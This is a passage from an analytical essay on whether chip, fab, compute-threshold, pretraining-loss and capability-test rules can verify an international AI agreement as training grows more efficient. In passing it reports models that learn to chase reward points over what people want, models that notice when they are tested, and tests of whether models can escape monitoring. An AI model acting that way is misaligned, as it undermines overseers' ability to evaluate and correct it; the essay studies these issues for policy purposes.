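Legacy chips fall below a tenth of the total after about 4.4 years. A hundredfold gain in algorithmic efficiency takes 4.2 years if efficiency grows 3x a year and 2.6 years at 6x. The gain therefore takes about as long as replacing the chips at the slower rate, and less time at the faster one. At 36x a year, the same capability would need only about 25 H100s by the time the first chip with the new feature shipped.

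The legacy share also understates the problem, because a cheat needs a certain number of chips, however small a share of the world's total that is. Two more years of growth at 2.6x a year would leave 6.8 times as much unprotected computing power as there is today. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's 2026 output alone at 23 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 700 runs on 32,000 H100s each. If 1% of that output went missing, it would be enough for about seven such runs.

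Epoch AI estimates that chips typically last three to six years. With a two-year design delay, most of the last legacy chips would be gone five to eight years after design began, although any kept in storage could last longer.

Growth may not continue at 2.6x either. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. An agreement that restrained AI would presumably reduce demand for new chips, so the stock would turn over more slowly. If the stock's growth fell to 1.5x a year, legacy chips would still make up 30% of the total three years after the new ones began shipping.

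Governments don't have to wait for legacy chips to be replaced, though. Under MIRI's draft, any chips that inspectors can't verify stay switched off. That deals with the legacy chips inspectors know about, but a year after the new chips began shipping, it could mean switching off 38% of the world's AI computing power. Legacy chips in declared data centres could instead stay on while inspectors watched them. According to Epoch AI, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, so an agreement between the two would cover most of the places inspectors need to go.

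### What a retrofit can change

A retrofit adds a check to a chip already in use. The cheapest kind is a firmware update. O'Gara and colleagues point out that this may be enough for some mechanisms, because they can use security features that chips already have.

A firmware update can change the rules a chip applies, the reports it sends and the programs it accepts. It can also fix programming mistakes, and can often add a new signature method if the chip has enough memory and speed. But it can't add a missing sensor, give a processor access to data that never passes through it, stop circuits from leaking a secret, or change a key that the factory made permanent. It also helps only on chips whose owners install it.

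Adding hardware can do more. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG, the secure processor that sits beside an AI chip, in less than two years, and then fit it to existing chips. MIRI allows one to two years to fit such devices if governments already know where the chips are.

A rough calculation makes this plausible. If the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts sit eight to a server, there are about 2.5 million servers. A thousand teams, each fitting devices to ten servers a day, would finish in about 250 working days. Two more years of growth would make the job several times larger, so it would help to start registering and sealing chips even before the devices are ready.

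A retrofit could therefore protect nearly all declared chips in three or four years, but it couldn't reach undeclared chips that nobody has found. Over the same period, ordinary turnover would still leave between 15% and 38% of computing power unprotected.

### Chips from outside the monitored supply chain

China is the most important case, because it already makes many AI chips and American export controls give it a strong reason to make more. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal in computing power to 880,000 H100s, or less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as an H100, which first shipped in 2022.

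Even this output depends on foreign parts. The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and quickly supply it with data. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to run out this year. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

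Epoch AI concludes that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia this decade. For an agreement, the relevant comparison is between China's chip output and the number of chips a secret project needs. Huawei's 2026 output equals 27 times the 32,000 H100s in the example above, so China could fall further behind Nvidia every year and still make far more chips than such a project needs.

Such a project wouldn't need a secret factory if it could divert chips from a declared one. A standard wafer holds about 140 processor dies of the size Huawei uses, and each Ascend 950 takes two. If half the dies work, one wafer yields about 35 chips, with the combined speed of about 17 H100s. The project would need about 1,800 wafers. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis conservatively put the 2026 capacity of SMIC, China's leading chip maker, at 60,000 advanced wafers a month, so the project would use 0.25% of a year's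 capacity. A small error in the reported yield could hide the diversion, so inspectors would need to count the rejected dies as well as the finished chips.

Memory would be harder to divert. The same project needs about 64,000 Ascend chips, and Epoch AI estimates that Chinese suppliers can provide Huawei with enough high-bandwidth memory for only about 240,000 in 2026. Diverting a quarter of that supply would be difficult to hide. This suggests that inspectors should watch memory factories at least as closely as processor factories. The advantage won't last, however, because Epoch AI expects Chinese memory to support about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, and the project would need about 3% of that.

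Research could weaken the memory check sooner. Huawei already makes one version of the Ascend 950 with slower, more common memory, mainly for the part of inference that processes the user's prompt. Epoch AI notes that algorithmic advances could make such memory more useful. If training also worked well on this memory, the scarcest component would no longer limit a secret project.

Less efficient chips are easier to detect in use because they need more electricity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with Ascend chips equal to 81,000 H100s and 170 megawatts of power for its computers, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, a project of 32,000 H100-equivalents would draw 67 megawatts, well above the 10 megawatts at which satellites reliably detect a data centre. Efficiency gains of 6x a year would bring the project's power draw below that level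 in about a year.

Older factories add to the problem because there are many more of them and they don't need the machines that only ASML sells, though their chips are much slower. Suppose chips from an old factory did a tenth as much work per wafer and per watt as an Ascend 950. A secret project would then need ten times the wafers and electricity, which would probably be too conspicuous today. If algorithms became 6x more efficient each year, they would make up the difference in 1.3 years.

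Designers can also get more from old equipment. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding, to reach densities that SMIC can't print in a single layer. The first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030. AI might bring that date forward by improving the design, but the manufacturer would still have to learn to make the stacks without ruining too many of them.

A state might find a wholly new way to make chips, such as a process that works in a small building with ordinary laboratory equipment, but this is speculative. Scher and Thiergart warn about new manufacturing methods, but they assume superintelligent systems, and even those would need experiments. If a full production test takes five months, engineers can run only two or three in a row each year, although they can run many at once and test single steps faster. A secret factory of this kind is therefore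 unlikely before governments can retrofit existing chips. Diversion of chips from ordinary factories is a more immediate risk.

Chips can also go missing after they leave the factory. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes trade figures consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Public records were enough to find the gap, but Epoch AI published it in September 2026, long after the servers had arrived.

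### Why a broken key is hard to replace

A chip holds a private key that signs its messages, and usually also the manufacturer's public key, or a short fingerprint of it, which it uses to check that new firmware is genuine. The factory makes these permanent so that an attacker can't swap in their own, which also means they can't be replaced later if they need repair. Designers can include spare keys, but they have to decide how many, and for which signature methods, before production starts.

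A checker who discovers that someone has extracted a chip's private key can revoke it, but the chip can then no longer prove its identity. A technique that extracts the key from one chip will probably work on every chip of the same design.

Researchers have broken the security of commercial processors many times, and have extracted signing keys from protected areas meant to keep them secret. The cost of extracting a key from each chip may not deter a state. If each extraction cost $1,000, breaking 32,000 chips would cost $32 million. The chips themselves would cost about $1.3 billion at $40,000 each, roughly what Epoch AI assumes for one of Nvidia's current chips.

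AI speeds up the search for such flaws. Anthropic says its model Claude Mythos Preview can find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. Finding flaws in physical hardware is harder to automate because someone has to handle the chip, but AI can still study the design and the firmware. These abilities also spread quickly. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models in cyber capabilities by six to seven months.

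Defenders who use the best closed models first would therefore have about half a year before everyone else had similar tools. That may be long enough to find a firmware flaw and send out a fix, but it is far too short to replace the chips themselves. A chip designed in 2027, first sold in 2029 and used for six years has to withstand the attack tools of 2035. Designers should use AI to search for flaws before production, but they will be limited to the tools available at that time.

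### AI research on the mathematics of signatures

Extracting keys requires physical access to each chip. A mathematical weakness in a signature method could be much worse, because an attacker might work out private keys from the public ones and imitate any chip without touching it. AI systems began to find weaknesses of this kind in 2026.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was only a proposal, and the attack affected no system in use.

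On 30 November, Anthropic published results about lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind ML-DSA, one of the US government's new standards for digital signatures. The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. The number of steps grows with the problem's size n roughly like n^(log n), instead of exponentially, like 2^n. If n doubles from 512 to 1,024, 2^n rises from 2^512 to 2^1024, while n^(log₂ n) rises only from 2^81 to 2^100. These figures leave out large constants, which make the real attack require far more computation.

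The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of experts who saw the results in advance, concludes that the attack is far from practical. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version of ML-DSA, and older attacks, which are also impractical, need far fewer operations than the new one. ML-DSA also keeps n at 256 and gains strength by adding components, so the improvement doesn't carry over directly. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, and some of its results strengthen the case for lattices without the special structure that ML-DSA uses. But the panel expects others to improve the attack soon.

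In a statement on 3 December, NIST (2026), which sets the standards, said it had assessed the results and remained confident in them. It urged organisations to move to the new standards much faster. It also called on cryptographers to revisit their projections, given how quickly AI is improving as a tool for analysis.

The older methods now look like the more pressing problem. On 2 December, US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography in current use but pose no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results and don't affect the new standards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have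 always existed'* that the companies won't publish their methods and will move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027.

The change will take longer for chips. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out which older standards organisations should replace and with what. An American order from June gives the most important government systems until 2031 to change their digital signatures. A chip sold today with an older signature method could stay in use until 2032. According to Matishak and Martin, the National Security Agency warned that buying equipment without the new protections could require "costly hardware replacement".

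Secrecy creates a further problem for an agreement between rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government what they had found. Outsiders can't tell whether the weakness affects the signatures on AI chips. If it does, the US might know how to forge a chip's report while China does not, and China would then have little reason to trust signed reports from American data centres. Chinese laboratories could also make similar discoveries and keep them from the US.

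The panel recommends combining methods that rest on different mathematics and building systems in which engineers can quickly replace a method that fails. For example, a chip could sign every report with two methods, one chosen by each government, so that a forger would have to break both. For the permanent keys that check firmware, designers would have to build in both methods from the start. These measures would help with future chips, but some chips already in use can't be changed.

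### Checks that survive a broken chip

Supporters of verification reply that no agreement should depend on a chip's secrets alone. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical inspections could start immediately. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure nobody removes any. A better attack on digital signatures wouldn't affect a physical count, although inspectors would have to protect the cameras' recordings.

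Tamper-evident seals help inspectors tell whether someone opened a server between visits. An inspector closes the server with a seal whose random pattern is very hard to copy, photographs it, and compares the seal with the photograph on the next visit. Someone could still open the server, but doing so unnoticed would be much harder. Some FlexHEG designs also destroy the chip if the enclosure detects tampering. This protects the key even if nobody visits for months, but an accident could also destroy an expensive chip.

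Using several kinds of check helps if they fail for different reasons. Three independent checks that each catch half of all violations together catch 88%. But if two of them rely on the same signature method and someone breaks it, only the third still works, and the figure falls to 50%. A location ping, a signed usage meter and a signed list of programs could all depend on one key. A ping, a seal and a whistleblower programme are much less likely to fail together.

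This works well for registered chips and makes slow hardware replacement less dangerous. It works less well for unregistered chips, because inspectors would have nothing to seal and no one to visit. It also requires far more access than a remote check, and a government could withdraw that access during a crisis. The other side would at least notice when its inspectors were turned away, whereas it might get no warning of a forged signature.

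## Whether rules on chips and fabs outlast rules on models

Supporters of the second view expect rules on chips and chip factories (fabs) to stay useful longer than rules on models. Governments have had both kinds of rules for a few years, which provides a short record to compare with that prediction.

### Four kinds of rule

The rules differ in what they attach to.

- Rules on factories and tools limit who can make advanced chips, or who can buy the machines for making them.
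- Rules on chips limit who can buy or own chips above a certain performance.
- Rules on training compute apply to any model trained with more than a set number of operations. Inspectors may do the counting on chips, but the rule sorts models.
- Rules on model properties apply to any model that reaches a certain measurement, such as a pretraining loss or a score on a test of dangerous skills.

A rule lasts if outsiders can still observe what it applies to and if that thing remains closely linked to the risk. Chips do well on the first condition, since an inspector in 2030 could count H100s as easily as today. But their link to the risk would weaken if efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, because each H100 would by then do work that takes about 1,300 of them now. Tests of dangerous skills measure something very close to the risk, but outsiders can't test a model if they don't know it exists.

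### The American definition of an advanced chip

The United States first defined which AI chips needed an export licence for China on 7 October 2022. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip had to meet two conditions to fall under the rule:

1. Its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, came to 4,800 or more.
2. It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

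Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia had a version for China, the A800, within weeks. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* reported that its links ran at 400 gigabytes a second and that its other main specifications were the same or nearly so. Nvidia later made a similar version of the H100, the H800. SemiAnalysis says hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s went to China.

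Slower links mattered less than the rule's designers had assumed. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, partly by writing software that made better use of the links. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that chips just below the thresholds could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones, according to CSET.

The revision came a year later, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It dropped link speed altogether and kept the score, now called total processing performance. It also added performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the chip's processor dies in square millimetres. A data-centre chip now needed a full licence if

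- its score was 4,800 or more, or
- its score was 1,600 or more and its density was 5.92 or more.

The A800 still scored 4,992, so it now needed a licence. Chips somewhat below these limits fell into a second band with lighter requirements, which Export Compliance Daily describes. CSET explains that the bureau chose not to simply lower the score threshold to 1,600 because that would have included gaming chips and discontinued data-centre chips that nobody wanted to restrict.

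The Bureau of Industry and Security described the density limit as a way to preempt future workarounds, and it does make them more expensive. To sell a data-centre chip with a score of 4,700 without a licence or notification, a designer would have to keep its density below 1.6. That would take more than 2,900 square millimetres of silicon, about three and a half times the area of an A100.

Nvidia still made a chip, the H20, that fell below the new limits. It scored 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which the second band began for chips of its density. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's speed but reads its memory about 20% faster, which helps with inference. As inference took up more of AI development, the score became a worse guide to how useful a chip was. Changing the definition of a restricted chip also couldn't stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips from cloud providers abroad.

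Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) noted how quickly the bureau had reworked its thresholds, which is unusual for a regulator. CSET wrote that the Biden administration expected to need yearly updates. The chips stayed easy to observe, and anyone could calculate the score from a data sheet, but the first definition lasted only 13 months before its replacement took effect. Engineers at one company got around it without help from automated research.

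An agreement wouldn't necessarily do better. If it limited what chip makers could sell, they would have the same reason to design chips just under the limit. Link speed looks like a particularly poor criterion. The American government dropped it in 2023, and MIRI had to add a memory limit in 2026 because distributed training had made its own link-speed rule too weak.

### Rules on fabs and their tools

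The best evidence for the second view is that the Netherlands has never let ASML ship an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine to China. The rule is very simple, and nobody has had to adjust a threshold because a machine either uses extreme-ultraviolet light or doesn't. China still has no working substitute.

Rules on less advanced equipment have needed more revision. SMIC makes processors for Huawei with older machines by printing a single layer in several passes, which is slower and produces more defective chips. The United States revised its equipment controls in October 2023, on the same day it revised its chip definition, and again in December 2024, when it also restricted high-bandwidth memory.

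Fabs are also a good place to apply rules on chips. Under the 2023 revision, a fab that makes chips for outside customers must investigate any design that will have more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. CSET notes that fabs can't work out a chip's performance score from the design files they receive, so the bureau gave them features to look for that are easier to recognise.

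More efficient training would also weaken the ban on selling extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, but that ban will probably remain effective the longest because the machines take so long to develop.

### Thresholds for training compute

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer can contest this, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold or change it. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26 FLOP and includes later training, such as reinforcement learning, in the total. New York's RAISE Act uses the same number, according to 机器之心.

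The American threshold was outdated within about a year of SB 53's signing, since most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models fell below it. The EU's threshold has held up better only because it started ten times lower. Lowering the American threshold to the EU's level, as Anthropic proposes, would extend its useful life by about 1.3 years if efficiency improves sixfold a year. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

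Regulators can still use a threshold that misses some frontier models to decide which companies to look at first. A company that trains even one model above the threshold also draws attention to its other models. But the threshold can't serve as a safety limit, because it can't guarantee that every model below it is safe.

Political decisions have ended other rules, on both models and chips, before technology could make them obsolete. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025, for reasons unrelated to algorithmic efficiency. In its last days, the Biden administration limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. The Trump administration withdrew those limits in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The government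 also began requiring a licence to export the H20 in April 2025, then decided that summer to allow sales again, although the chip hadn't changed.

These cases suggest that a government changing its mind endangers an agreement at least as much as a new training method does. They shouldn't count as evidence of how long either kind of rule lasts.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss

A rule could avoid the problem of cheaper training by measuring the model itself. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI companies compare their models by perplexity and use it to set shared safety standards. He suggests "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Companies would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor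 AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One such milestone might be a replacement for today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity. For a text of N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

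Pachocki's reasons are that one number summarises a broad range of abilities, that it doesn't hit a ceiling as ordinary tests do, and that it could give early warning of abilities nobody has thought to test. Developers can also measure it before they start reinforcement learning. In an agreement, a limit on loss would also still apply if a new method reached the same loss with a tenth of the computing power, whereas a compute threshold would have to fall tenfold.

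He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI's best unreleased model was at 0.732 in November. OpenAI would reach that range in two and a half to four months at the rate Cotra and Denain fitted for 2026, or in about one and a half to two and a half years at the earlier rate. A limit in this range could therefore start to matter early in 2027, long before anyone could install new verification hardware.

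### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered on 4 December. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most basic is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. He compared the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
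| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The three Claude Sonnet models with equal losses show the same pattern. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss would have missed nearly all of the company's progress until late 2025.

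The second drawback he gives is that companies could easily make their loss look worse than it is. Suppose a developer adds a meaningless symbol to the vocabulary and has the model always give it 5% of the probability. Every pᵢ falls by 5%, so the loss rises by −ln(0.95), about 0.05. The loss of OpenAI's unreleased model would rise from 0.732 to 0.783, making it appear weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.761. The developer could then remove the symbol to restore the model's original performance.

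Auditors would catch a trick that crude, but Kaplan lists changes that look like ordinary research decisions, such as a different learning rate at the end of training or an extra training objective. These changes would do the company almost no commercial harm, because customers don't pay for a low loss. A company could look worse on a broad capability index only by selling a worse product or lying.

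Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that it may be unclear what counts as cheating. A company might have good reasons to train its models to predict several tokens at once, and the old measure would then no longer apply. Automated research could make a loss limit obsolete in this way without anyone intending it.

Finally, Kaplan expects a limit on pretraining to lead companies to train smaller base models with more reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be less safe. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning tasks, and a mistake in how one of them awards points can teach a model to chase points instead of doing what people want. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less, with the score for misaligned behaviour falling from 3.19 for Haiku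 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This evidence is thin because it covers only four models and Fable 5.2 was also the best at noticing that it was being tested. Kaplan acknowledges that stronger pretraining also has a safety drawback, because it lets models do more without writing down their reasoning.

Whether or not Kaplan is right about safety, the shift would be bad for verification, because it would move development to the stage where chip checks are weakest.

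Davidmanheim raises the smaller problem that a limit on loss per token would be stricter on Anthropic than on OpenAI, because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word. If two models predict a passage equally well and one splits it into 25% more tokens, its loss per token is 20% lower. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to adjust for, and they are right, since a checker can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead.

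Larsen and colleagues still think a loss limit would be better than nothing, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. They expect people to notice the worst cheating and improve the standard over time. However, they find it plausible that reinforcement learning could turn existing base models into superhuman AI researchers. If so, a loss limit alone would come too late to stop automated research.

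### Rules based on capability tests

Many AI companies already have rules of this kind, though most are voluntary. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers name in advance the capabilities that would be intolerably risky without enough safeguards. One such capability is helping people with only basic technical knowledge make and use biological weapons. A developer can test for this by having novices simulate the main steps, some with the model and some without, and comparing how often each group succeeds.

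Rules based on capability tests are linked more directly to the risk than any other kind. Better training methods don't change what a test result means, because a model that makes novices much more successful at harmful tasks is dangerous whether it took 10^24 or 10^26 FLOP to train. But the tests become less useful over time.

Many tests become too easy. Understanding AI traces this for MMLU, a test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting the results. A test that every model passes can still show that a model is above an old danger threshold, but it is no use for setting the next one because it can't show which models are far above the old one.

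Test results also depend on how testers use the model. A model that fails a test may pass it months later without retraining if it has better software tools or more reasoning time. Models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested. Pachocki expects this problem to worsen as loss falls, which would make good results less reassuring as models become more dangerous.

Scher and Thiergart list three further difficulties that rival governments would face: making sure the tested model is the real one, protecting both sides' secrets, and having tests that work. No hardware can help with the third. A trusted execution environment could help with the first two by running only code that both sides have approved, although current chips may not withstand an attack by a state.

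### How the rules compare

| What the rule attaches to | Example | Unit | What outdates it | Revisions so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories and tools | Controls on chip-making machines | Type and precision of machine | Older machines used in new ways; home-grown machines; training that works on cruder chips | Ban on extreme-ultraviolet sales to China unchanged; other US controls revised in 2023 and 2024 |
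| Chips | US export definition of 2022 | Speed × bit length; density | Chips redesigned to fit; a shift to work that needs other features | Link speed dropped and density added in 2023; H20 restricted, then allowed, in 2025 |
| Training compute | EU AI Act; SB 53; RAISE Act | FLOP per model | More efficient training | SB 53 and RAISE still at 10^26; Anthropic proposes 10^25 |
| Pretraining loss | OpenAI's proposal | Average loss on an agreed text | Reinforcement learning; new training objectives; gaming | None, as it is only a proposal |
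| Capability tests | Companies' safety frameworks | Test score, or how much a model helps novices | Tests that become too easy; better tools; models that recognise tests | Developers replace worn-out tests, such as MMLU |

The record only partly supports the second view. The rule on extreme-ultraviolet machines has lasted longest, but the first definition of an advanced chip became outdated about as quickly as the 10^26 threshold. How long a rule lasts seems to depend mostly on how easily someone can change the measured quantity without giving up what they want. Slowing a chip's links to avoid the first definition was cheap, whereas replacing ASML's machines is extremely expensive.

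### Accounting for chips like uranium

Some proposals would avoid fine distinctions between chips by accounting for all the important ones, as inspectors already do for nuclear material. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines how well such systems have worked. States declare how much material they have and where it is, and inspectors check these declarations by measuring the material and watching the sites. They look for secret sites largely by investigating tips from intelligence agencies.

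The strongest verification systems have had no known major failures, but their weaker predecessors have. For decades, inspections under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq nearly built a bomb despite the inspections, and governments then gave inspectors stronger powers to look beyond declared sites. A chip registry would have the same weakness, since inspectors who concentrated on registered chips could miss unregistered ones.

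Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, checking large-scale AI training could be no harder than problems that nuclear inspectors have already solved. The preparation includes secure ways to check chips without exposing secrets. It also includes a limited early system with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly, since all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. Rough calculations suggest that direct inspection costs would be similar to or lower than those of nuclear inspections.

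But Baker's optimism is about whether states can check the accounts. The nuclear comparison works less well for how long the numbers in an AI agreement stay meaningful. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that figure is fairly stable because it depends on physics. If weapon design improved as fast as algorithmic efficiency, at 6x a year, the amount would fall to about 4 kilograms after one year and 0.7 after two, and inspectors would have to measure ever smaller losses. Baker recognises the problem and says compute thresholds should ideally change as training becomes more efficient.

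Missile treaties are a closer match. The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count well. The count stayed accurate, but the same number of launchers became much more destructive because both superpowers kept adding missiles that carried several warheads each. Later treaties limited warheads too, and START I used inspections as well as satellites.

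### Combining the rules

Instead of a loss limit, Kaplan proposes that companies keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score measured after training, tests of whether models can escape monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators inside the companies would check the figures, including those for unreleased models.

What a rule covers depends greatly on whether it applies to anything that passes one limit or only to things that pass all of them. The 2022 chip definition applied only to chips that exceeded both limits, so Nvidia could escape it by changing one number. The 2023 version applied to chips that exceeded either of two limits. Kaplan's figures show the same effect for models. Suppose an agreement limits loss to 0.89 and the capability score to 145. GPT-4.5 and o3 are both allowed if a model must pass both limits to break the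 rule, but both are forbidden if passing either one is enough. The stricter version would also stop more harmless models, which is justified for a limit on the most dangerous systems but probably not for ordinary regulation.

Even a good set of model measurements covers only models that someone has declared. Rules on chips and fabs are needed for the rest, because they limit how much computing power a secret project can get. They in turn depend on model measurements to show when their own thresholds are out of date. A combined system might work like this:

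1. Inspectors track chips from the factory onwards and investigate any that go missing.
2. Training above a compute threshold leads to an examination of the model.
3. The examiners measure its loss and test its capabilities.
4. If models near the threshold turn out to be more capable than expected, the parties lower the threshold and the number of chips that anyone may keep unmonitored.

MIRI's draft agreement has a technical body to do much of this. The arrangement uses loss as a gauge instead of a limit, and the capability tests in the same step cover reinforcement learning, so it matters less that loss doesn't capture it. The arrangement would still miss a method that one side had discovered in secret and never used in a declared model.

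The parties would also have to act quickly on what they learned. When companies asked for more notice of new chip rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. The bureau itself took a year to revise its rules, which was fast for a regulator. If efficiency grows 6x a year, a year-old compute threshold is six times too high.
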